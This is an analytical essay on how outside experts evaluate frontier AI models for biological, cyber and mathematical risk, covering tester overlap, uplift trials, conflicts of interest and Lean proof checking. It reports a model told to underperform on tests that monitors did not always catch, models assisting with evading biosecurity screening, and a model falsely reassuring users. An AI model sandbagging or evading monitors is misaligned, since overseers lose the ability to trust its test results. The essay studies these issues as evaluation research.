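At OpenAI, experts helped set the warning threshold for a test in which a model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI chose 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, after internal discussions and the survey of 14 outside experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, far enough below the threshold that a slightly different one would not have changed the result. But OpenAI, which calls setting the threshold difficult, does not report how much the 14 answers varied. If half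 of the experts had suggested 0.35, the average would hide the fact that the model had passed the level they considered a warning.

Anthropic's text also omits the total number of red-teamers, how the company chose them and how long they worked. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, estimates that there may have been fewer than ten, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Existing reporting standards do not require these details. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three companies' reports with a standard called STREAM. STREAM covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, so a company could follow it fully without disclosing how many red-teamers it had used.

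Google discloses less about who tests its models. Mowshowitz criticised the company for not naming the outside testers of Gemini 3, which leaves readers unable to check whether the testers are reputable. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind promises to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to Google.

### The same testers at several companies

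Several organisations appear in the safety testing of both Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Organisation | Work related to Anthropic's models | Work related to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Virology tests and a review of a company risk report | Virology tests and pre-release testing of at least four models |
| Dyno Therapeutics | Tests of biological prediction and design | A test of biological prediction |
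| Gryphon Scientific, which Deloitte bought in 2024 | Long virology tasks, under Deloitte's name | Questions about practical laboratory knowledge |
| AISI | Testing of Claude Mythos 5.2 | Cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |

Anthropic and OpenAI also measure their models against the same 36 virologists, who took the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of them scored below OpenAI's o3. Anthropic considers a model's score notable if it reaches the virologists' average of 22.1 percent, while OpenAI uses 31 percent, roughly the score that only the best fifth of them reached. Both thresholds are too low if these virologists were less skilled than the people a weapons programme would employ.

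The overlap has advantages. A tester who has seen several companies' models can compare them and already knows how to get good work out of them. OpenAI argues that long relationships let testers learn its policies and refine their attacks. Irregular, the security company that tested GPT-6 Astra, had tested the same three groups of attack skills before. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists those tests under the company's earlier name, Pattern Labs.

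However, reassuring results from two companies are weaker evidence if both companies' tests came from the same organization. Anthropic plans to stop using a SecureBio test about evading biosecurity screening, because the test's automatic grading may reject answers that would work and accept some that would not. OpenAI's card reports results on a more advanced SecureBio test in the same area. GPT-6 Astra gave the first answer to get full marks, but SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer would be efficient or reliable in practice. A mistake by SecureBio about what works could therefore affect both companies' risk assessments.

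OpenAI has used some newer sources of expertise. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory simulation from Sequitur Research and 21 unpublished experimental results that the company collected from seven academics. A model cannot look up unpublished results, and its predictions can be checked against what happened in the experiments, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Seven people is still a small group, and their experiments cover only a little of biology.

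### Expert opinion and uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't. In the laboratory trial whose result virologists overestimated, researchers randomly assigned novices to two groups. Five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI models (5.2 percent).

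The trial used models from 2025. That year, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent product as having "High" biological capability, its label for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the product had this capability and was acting as a precaution.

An expert panel can find a model useful even when a trial finds no benefit, because the panel and the trial involve different users. Anthropic reports that users who know how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tend to catch its mistakes, while other users carry them forward. A novice could therefore end up with a failed experiment by following advice that could save a virologist a week.

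Red-teamers also rate a plan rather than its execution, and even the highest feasibility rating only means that a motivated expert could carry the plan out. The novices had to do the laboratory work themselves, and a good plan doesn't provide manual skill or the experience needed to notice that something has gone wrong.

Panels also have to guess what would have happened without the model. In Anthropic's planning exercise, teams had to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without Mythos 5.1. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of 32 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. They may be right, but after using a tool for 16 hours, people are poorly placed to judge how they would have done without it. A group working without the model would have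 shown the difference directly.

The weakness of trials is their small size. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, so the result is compatible with AI having raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points, nearly doubling it. If AI had doubled the rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the increase. An 80 percent chance would have required about 630 participants. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models did not make virology easy for novices, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

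Trials are also slow compared with the release of new models. OpenAI still treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, partly because the model scored above the warning level on three of four relevant tests. It accepts that further laboratory trials may change this conclusion. Anthropic sometimes skips uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because it expects the trials to make no difference to the decision.

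A cheaper option is a trial in which people write a laboratory plan and specialists count its serious errors. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, alongside its expert red-teaming. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the model's system card, lists an average of 4.3 critical failures per plan with this model and more than 6 in the comparison. It also lists a median rating of 2 out of 4 from a dozen or more experts. Both the trial and the expert panel indicated that the model helped, but that plans made with it still contained several errors that could make them fail. Neither method tested whether anyone could carry out the plans.

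### What a negative finding shows

Suppose that a proportion p of people with a certain background could get seriously dangerous help from a model. A company picks n of them at random, and all of them fail. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5 percent gives the highest value of p that the result leaves plausible, by the usual statistical standard:

| Specialists who all fail | Share of similar people who might still succeed |
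|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 10% |
| 100 | up to 3% |

Even after ten specialists have failed, as many as one in four similar people could still succeed. Shared training weakens the result further. If the correlation between specialists' errors is 0.3, ten of them provide about as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones, and the upper limit on the success rate rises to roughly 67 percent.

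These limits are also valid only if the company chose its specialists at random from the people it worries about. The calculation can't correct for the possibility that a real attacker is less skilled than the red-teamers, or spends months with the model instead of days.

The chemistry ratings for Mythos 5.1 show how much the choice of experts matters. Two experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. If Anthropic had hired only one of them, it could have reached either conclusion. The card doesn't explain the difference. The three may have worked on different problems, or the third may have been less skilled at using the model.

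For a risk assessment, the two high ratings matter more than the 0, because one person who gets useful help shows that the model can give it. A median gives every rating equal weight, so it suits questions about typical users better than questions about the worst case.

Formal credentials only roughly predict who will get the most from a model. In the planning exercise for Mythos 5.1, two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. However, specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that was missing from the model's responses. With only five teams, differences between individuals could explain most of these results.

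Tests of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability show that a negative finding can depend on the test conditions. OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning systems with all protections in place, but OpenAI's own experts saw the same model break into a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular worked without public internet access, while OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The two groups may also have meant different things by "hardened". Still, someone who had seen only Irregular's result would have underestimated the model.

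The *Review of the CB risk determination* describes a possible similar problem in one automated biology test of Mythos 5.1. The test compared the model with 57 people at the leading edge of machine learning for biology. The model's resources were worth about $50, and the reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times as much. If that estimate is right, some of the model's apparent weakness came from its smaller budget.

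A model might also underperform on purpose in tests. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do this, the company's monitors could not always detect it. That is different from a model underperforming without being told to, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved than its predecessor overall. Still, the monitors' misses are another reason for evaluators to treat a failed test as a lower limit on ability, as OpenAI does in its card.

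### The case for the practice

Companies and testers can reply that a decision rarely has to rest on a negative finding alone. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, and applies the corresponding safeguards. It also restricts the model's help with sensitive biology research, although it concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that companies now make many such decisions in the grey area below a threshold, and proposes formal warning levels for that area. An expert panel that wrongly clears a model therefore does less damage if the safeguards work.

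Experts also find problems that automatic tests miss. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's warning level of 0.80. Red-teamers working with it found that some of its figures were guesses and some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten. Until someone challenged it, the model also reassured users that real obstacles were not a problem. The automatic scores alone might have led Anthropic to overestimate how reliable the model is as an assistant.

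Outside testers can find faults in time for a company to fix them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version of the model, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, and released the model on 17 November. The version with all its safeguards on had already refused every request, so the public was probably never exposed to this fault. The fix still added a second layer of protection.

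That test succeeded quickly because SecureBio was looking for a fault that is obvious when it occurs. Proving that no such fault exists would take much longer than testers usually get. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, long enough to find that it scored above all the human experts on tests of biological knowledge, but the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards found a way past certain screening systems. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* judged that the method would be inconvenient for a malicious person to use, a kind of assessment that still needs a specialist.

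Comparisons between models are also easier to defend than absolute ratings. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model as no more helpful than the older one. If a biologist was too strict or too lenient, that bias affected both ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also argues by comparison. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the weaknesses that had ruled out the higher threshold, so Anthropic reached the same conclusion.

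A chain of such comparisons can be no more reliable than the judgement it starts from. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called its finding that the model was below the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Later models needed to be only slightly better to reach the higher threshold, which nobody has defined numerically.

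Mowshowitz expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and doubts the current method will reveal this in advance. The results for Mythos 5.2 give both sides some support. No plan from its exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests the model was still far from replacing a leading specialist. But graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier.

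## Who pays the experts, and how much control do AI companies gain?

Anthropic arranged the exercises in which specialists rated plans made with Claude Mythos 5.2, and decided what to publish about them. AI companies also pay for many of the tests that outside organisations run, and sometimes own the questions. The company whose model is being tested can therefore also be the evaluator's customer and its only source of access to the model.

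### Conflict of interest, influence and capture

An evaluator has a conflict of interest if it stands to gain or lose from the result. A contract, donation or shareholding is enough to create one, even if the evaluator does honest work.

A company influences an evaluation if its involvement changes the result. To show this, researchers need to compare the result with what it would have been without that involvement. For example, a second team can repeat the test without the company's money, or graders can mark the same answers again without knowing whose model wrote them.

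Capture occurs when evaluators come to serve the interests of the companies they evaluate. It is a lasting bias, so one changed result can't establish it. If evaluators who depend on AI companies declared 90 percent of models safe and independent ones declared 80 percent safe, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require about 200 evaluations from each group. There are too few frontier models for that, so the best evidence for now comes from contracts, ownership and how companies treat evaluators who publish bad news.

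### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several potential funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch AI says the agreement let it test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but barred it from showing the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

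The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the agreements covered only the problems, and that most of the mathematicians expected that only Epoch AI would use their work.

Epoch AI could not publicly name OpenAI as the sponsor without the company's permission. It asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. The agreement did allow Epoch AI to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Many of them never heard this, and Epoch AI was responsible for that omission.

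On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2 percent of FrontierMath, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. The same day, Epoch AI added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", without explaining that OpenAI owned the problems.

In January 2025, *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* objected that contributors had not known who was paying or who would see their problems, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on them was only verbal. One contributor doubted that a written promise would be much better, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it. The post also criticised the headline score because OpenAI had published no breakdown by difficulty. A quarter of the problems were at mathematical olympiad level, so a model could in principle have scored 25 percent by solving only those.

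Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI accepted much of the criticism. "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent," he wrote. Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on a holdout set, a group of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not have. Epoch AI was still writing that set, so the score had no independent check for at least a month after the announcement.

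### Did access to the problems help OpenAI?

A developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. Researchers try many small changes to a model and keep those that raise its score, and difficult new problems help them tell which changes work. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* suggests that OpenAI could also have used FrontierMath's solutions to check a process reward model, which scores each step of another model's reasoning.

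OpenAI denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3 in any way. This is plausible because the problems were only a few months old when it announced o3. One commenter on the post doubts that OpenAI's access gave it a large advantage, because it could have hired mathematicians to write a similar set. The access probably saved OpenAI some time and money. Its rivals had only a few public samples, so their scores could not be compared with OpenAI's on equal terms.

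The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, dismissed the planned holdout set as an illusion. OpenAI would own the statements of the set's 50 problems and lack only the solutions, so it could pay other mathematicians to solve them. At five hours a problem and $90 an hour, solving all 50 would cost only $22,500. Finding specialists in each branch of mathematics would be harder.

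Epoch AI later withheld more from OpenAI for the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* gives the numbers for the first version of the benchmark:

| What OpenAI had | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution | 247 | 30 |
| Problem only | 53 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 20 |

Romer's objection does not apply to the 20 problems that OpenAI never received, at least until Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model on them, which sends the text to the company's servers. But both holdout sets are too small to reveal a modest advantage. If access to the solutions raised a model's score from 25 to 35 percent on the 247 problems, and the model still scored 25 percent on the other 53, comparing the two groups would detect the difference only about one time in three.

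Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version, which scored about 10 percent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that the model did worse than OpenAI had originally stated. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different version of the model, so the gap does not prove that its figure was false. Epoch AI was still willing to publish a score that embarrassed its funder. Romer was partly right, because outsiders could test only the version that OpenAI chose to release.

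OpenAI's funding created a clear conflict of interest. OpenAI also decided when Epoch AI could name it as the sponsor, which affected what the public knew. No published evidence shows that OpenAI changed any score Epoch AI reported.

Epoch AI has since improved its disclosure. Its current FrontierMath page states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists donations of more than $100,000 and names OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its collaborators. Epoch AI also promised to tell contributors about company funding and access to data before those contributors start work.

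Epoch AI also changed the terms of ownership. It alone owns its newer benchmark of unsolved problems, and it sells access to the programs that check solutions. *FrontierMath* commits the organisation to offering that access to everyone on the same terms, but OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026. An evaluator can therefore depend on one customer even when equal terms prevent any company from getting special treatment.

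### Donations to First Proof

First Proof, the test of research-level proofs, had no funding for its first batch. Before the second, its organisers requested unrestricted donations from companies whose systems they might test, and Anthropic and OpenAI donated. Abouzaid and colleagues state that these donations pay for creating the problems and assessing the answers, including modest research funding for each referee. None of the money goes to the editorial board or the directors. The organisers raised separate money from foundations to test systems from non-commercial teams.

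Moskowitz reports that the companies' money came with "no strings". First Proof publishes its expenses, so readers can check where the money went, but not what the donors hoped to get for it.

The organisers also set terms that companies usually set for evaluators. They ran every system on their own cloud account and required permission to publish all the output, logs and code. They turned down offers to test unreleased models because they wanted results about systems that any mathematician could use. OpenAI's system took part in both graded batches on these terms, so a developer will evidently accept strict conditions if it wants the publicity.

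The editors, who decided the final verdicts in the second batch, knew which system had written each proof, though the referees did not. They had also asked the companies for donations. Their hardest decision went against an academic system, ProofCouncil, whose proof of Problem 8 they rejected. But the milder verdict would also have counted as a fail, and ProofCouncil still finished ahead of OpenAI's system. First Proof also published the referees' reports, so outsiders can compare every verdict with them.

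For its third batch, First Proof lists support from DARPA (the US defence research agency), two philanthropic funds and Google.org (Google's charitable arm), and new donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that the donors and entrants overlapped closely. OpenAI and Anthropic each entered a system, ProofCouncil used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and MerLean used OpenAI's. Only Humanize ran on a model from a company outside this group, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and it was the only system that passed no problems.

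That result suits the donors, who sell access to closed models, and First Proof put it in the headline of its press release. But in the same release it pointed out poor citations in GPT-6 Astra's proofs and warned that the cost of computing could become a barrier to mathematical research. Anthropic's own system passed only three problems. Blind marking makes favouritism towards the donors unlikely, and anyone who suspects it can have the published proofs marked again.

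In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Anna Gilbert, a mathematician who wrote a problem for the second batch, compares the situation to drug companies that sponsor academics, pay for research or even design the trials. First Proof's donors paid for a test that others designed, whereas OpenAI both paid for FrontierMath and owned its questions.

Gilbert recalls that the problem writers discussed whether they should be paid too. Mathematicians usually do such work for nothing, but she calls the resulting data "incredibly valuable". Taking money from the companies gives the writers a conflict of interest, but working unpaid means giving the companies that data for free.

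Academics can have conflicts of interest without taking company money. Jiang and colleagues, whose survey discusses First Proof's results, disclose that nine of them developed or led a system that First Proof tested. A research group that needs grants may care about its ranking as much as a company does. The expert-labour firm micro1, by contrast, had a commercial interest in Esposito and Zhang's paper.

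### Google's commission and Alibaba's audit

In 2025, Google commissioned Epoch AI to evaluate the mathematical abilities of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI kept editorial control, and its report included many unfavorable findings. For example, the model failed all ten attempts at each of two older olympiad problems, and it got a primary-school word problem wrong.

Paata Ivanisvili, one of two mathematicians whom Epoch AI hired to try the model, found false or irrelevant citations in six of his eight cases. He thought a competitor, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, was substantially better at citing sources. A company that controlled the text would probably have removed that comparison.

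The report also contained good news for Google, including record scores on FrontierMath. Even if Google had no say in the text, it decided to commission the evaluation and could have chosen a model it expected to do well. If companies commission such reports only for their best models, the reports can all be accurate and still, taken together, make the industry look better than it is. To detect this, readers would need a list of the evaluations that companies considered but did not commission.

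Alibaba did not need an outside evaluator to audit Humanity's Last Exam, since its own experts made the final decisions. The revised scores show no sign that it favoured its own model, and rival developers have a reason to look for subtler biases, because the new answer keys are also used to grade their models.

### Control over access and publication

Evaluators can refuse an AI company's money more easily than they can work without its permission. Before a release, only the developer can give testers access to the model, and the developer decides how long they have, which safeguards are on and what they may publish.

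METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Yet when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this, but readers could not know whether the approval process had changed the report. A developer could make this clear by letting evaluators publish a list of the changes it requested, with confidential details removed.

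Limited access to a model can restrict its evaluation even after its release. First Proof's problem writers tried their problems on several models to make sure the problems weren't too easy. They used only services that promised not to retain the text, which ruled out screening with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest public model. That model was included in the later test. Epoch AI had to type FrontierMath problems into Google's app by hand because Deep Think had no API.

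### Repeat business

Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers benchmark development, briefings and retainers with answers within 24 hours, and cites the FrontierMath commission as an example of Epoch's work. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid offending its client, even if the client never asks for anything. SecureBio may have a similar incentive because it has worked on tests of at least four OpenAI models and has also worked for Anthropic.

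Evaluators' need to protect their reputation discourages them from flattering the developers that pay them. A developer pays for an outside evaluation because people trust the evaluator more than they trust the developer, so an evaluator known for flattering its clients would have little to sell. Romer doubts that reputation restrains technology companies, because people may need to believe a false claim only until the company has won its market. His argument applies better to developers than to evaluators, who usually have no market to dominate and need people to keep believing them for years.

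Having several kinds of client also helps. Epoch AI's current and former clients include two investment firms and the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. These clients want accurate results, whichever company does best. An evaluator can survive losing a developer that provides a tenth of its income, but might not survive losing one that provides most of it.

Companies can also pool their money, which makes evaluators less dependent on any one donor. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a fund of more than $10 million with several philanthropists in 2023, partly to support independent evaluations. A grantee who criticises one company still has three others among the donors, but this would not protect a grantee whose work threatened the whole industry. The same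 four companies also founded the forum, which announces the grants.

Governments also fund research jointly with developers. UK AISI reports that OpenAI contributes £5.6 million of the £27 million available for a research programme on making AI systems behave as intended. The money goes to outside researchers, and expert reviewers help select them. The arrangement gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with a company it evaluates, although the money does not pay for AISI's tests of OpenAI's models.

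### Hiring the evaluators

A company can also gain influence by offering evaluators jobs. Gilbert repeats gossip, which she identifies as such, that OpenAI had hired most of Stanford's computer science faculty and had taken prominent mathematicians from top departments. The Stanford claim would be extraordinary if true, and it would be easy to check against the department's staff list. *Calabi-Yau at 50* contains a similar report about mathematicians, which gives that claim some support.

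Hiring leaves fewer independent experts even if it doesn't change anyone's judgement. If eight people in a subfield can check a frontier problem, and companies hire two and pay three more as consultants, only three remain without a conflict of interest. First Proof's target was three referees for each problem, so losing one more person would make a fully independent panel impossible.

The prospect of a job could also affect experts who still work at universities. First Proof required its problem writers to confirm that they would not work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. This kept writers off company payrolls during the second batch, but they could still hope for a job offer afterward. The published rules for choosing referees, who mark the companies' answers, include no similar commitment.

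A longer ban would give stronger protection but would probably deter some of the people First Proof most needs. Ruling out company work for two years is a much bigger sacrifice for a junior mathematician without a permanent post than for a tenured professor. The rule could therefore leave panels with older experts from fewer universities, which might increase the risk of shared errors.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

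In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, the data company that created Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. The deal made Meta, which develops its own models, part-owner of a company that publishes a ranking of models on the exam.

Meta can't have influenced the original exam through this stake, because the exam's organisers had collected and released the questions months earlier. The stake matters more for later decisions, such as which questions to correct, how to grade borderline answers and which models to test first. Outsiders can check scores on the 2,500 public questions by running the models themselves, but they can't check scores on the private set, which exists to reveal whether a developer has trained on the public questions. The private set would not work for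 this purpose on Meta's own models if Meta had access to it, though there is no public evidence that it does.

Some of Scale's customers reacted quickly to the deal. OpenAI, for instance, wound down its work with the firm. A developer reveals something about its plans when it orders expert-written tasks, and few would want a competitor to own half of the supplier. A supplier that gives up its independence can therefore lose business, although the customers who leave are protecting their own secrets. Readers of a public ranking can't apply the same pressure, because they have no contract to cancel.

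This kind of ownership can affect many benchmarks at once. Mercor, Scale AI, Surge AI and similar firms recruit experts to work on private training data and evaluations, and the same expert may do both. A developer that bought a large stake in one of these firms could learn which abilities its rivals were trying to improve and who was helping them.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. They can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process.

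They can also skip it if they search early and still can't find qualified evaluators. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example. A company that uses this exception must account for the resulting uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The shortage behind the exception is real, but AI companies can make it worse. Even acting in good faith, a developer that has hired the leading specialists in a narrow field, or signed them as consultants, is more likely to find nobody independent when it makes its public call. Twenty business days is also a short time to assemble a panel. First Proof announced its second batch in mid-March and needed several rounds of invitations to find 30 referees for June, even though nobody in its field needs a security clearance.

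Under the code, the company appoints the evaluators, so an outside evaluator can still depend on the company for future work. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

Illinois is the first US state to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. Yearly audits give the auditor regular access, but the repeat business can weaken the auditor's independence. Financial auditors have long had this problem, and US rules require the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to change after five years.

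Rotating auditors works in accounting because there are many accountants. In virology or nuclear weapons, an AI company might run out of qualified auditors after one or two changes. The number of specialists needed depends on what the auditors check. Someone with general auditing experience can check whether a company followed its own safety procedures, but only a specialist can judge whether it was right to conclude that a model can't replace a leading virologist.

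### Would complete separation make the tests worse?

Companies can argue that evaluators who refused all contact with them would produce worse tests, and First Proof's history gives this some support. Its first batch was unfunded and had no formal grading, while the second had funding, 30 referees and clear verdicts. Epoch AI approached other funders before it accepted OpenAI's offer, so FrontierMath might have been much smaller, or might not have existed, without a developer's money.

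Companies also know how to get the best results from their models. GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, for example, looked greater in OpenAI's own tests than in Irregular's. Computing costs can also make it hard for outside evaluators to match a company's results. A reader of *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* estimates that OpenAI spent around $400,000 to get its best score on a benchmark other than FrontierMath, enough to pay two or three researchers at Epoch AI.

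For many tests, other funders could fairly easily replace the companies' money. At $90 an hour, the 480 hours that First Proof's referees spent at Harvard would cost $43,200. Running all four systems cost another $9,116, although Scientific American reports that some single wrong answers cost almost $1,000 in fees. The total of about $52,000 leaves out travel and the work of writing the problems. Even if those doubled the cost, a $10 million fund could pay for nearly a hundred such rounds. A large foundation or a government could also afford the fees for all the current FrontierMath problems, which come to roughly $411,000 to $618,000.

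Companies have obtained some terms that the need for money and expertise does not explain. OpenAI could have paid for FrontierMath without owning the problems, as it later did when it paid for access to Epoch AI's unsolved problems. It could also have let Epoch AI name it as the funder from the start. An evaluator with a strong reputation can more easily insist on such terms than a new organisation seeking its first large contract, which was roughly the position of Epoch AI's benchmarking work in 2024.

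Access to unreleased models is much harder to replace than funding. SecureBio found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra before the public used the model only because OpenAI had given it early access. A foundation can pay for the specialists' time, but unless the law requires early access, the developer still decides whether they see the model soon enough to make a difference.

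## What could reduce the dependence on a few experts?

Training more specialists takes years, but evaluators can try to use less of the specialists' time by giving part of the work to a computer program, a model or someone with less training.

### A proof that nobody had read

Mathematics has gone furthest in reducing this dependence because a program can check some proofs completely. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a person or a model writes the proof as computer code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results. The kernel needs no knowledge of the subject, so it can check a proof in a field with only three experts just as well as it can check one from a textbook.

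On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published a four-page note, which did not contain the proof, and more than 17 million lines of Lean. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics around the proof and did not want to post an enormous document that nobody could read.

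Someone who read one line of the code per second, eight hours a day, would need about 600 days to finish. The people who develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they had confirmed four things:

- Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
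- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, which two independent tools confirmed.
- Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

Only checking the meaning of the statement required expertise in number theory. The rest required large computers and some knowledge of Lean, and anyone with both can repeat it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on the university's servers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports no errors and links to the scripts he used.

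People still have to trust the checkers. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on kernel bugs that could have let a false proof through. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding such bugs. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One, con-leche, has a proof of its own consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in the checker as long as the underlying set theory is consistent. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, which guards against faults in the software that runs con-leche.

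In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends using several checkers because a bug in one would hopefully not be in another. Having many checkers would be weak protection on its own, since the 27 independently developed programs in the 1986 experiment failed together more often than chance would predict. The consistency proof for con-leche, the checker Breitner created, therefore makes it more valuable than just one more checker. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

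### Who checks the statement?

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the right one. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

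The formal Riemann hypothesis once had a similar weakness. The zeta function has no value at the number 1, but Lean assigns it one anyway, and an early version of the statement depended on that value. If it had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Fukui recounts that two mathematicians noticed the problem and that David Loeffler and Michael Stoll then showed the value to be about −0.98. The current statement excludes the number 1. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before anyone had a proof. Experts had to write and correct the statement only once, and it would have served equally well for any other attempt at the problem.

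The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because Mathlib already included the zeta function. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions and supporting code. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important definitions. Reading them also requires a specialist, though it is a much smaller job than reading the proof.

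Someone also has to check that the formal theorem matches the main result of the paper it accompanies. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code among the results that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader could wrongly assume that it did.

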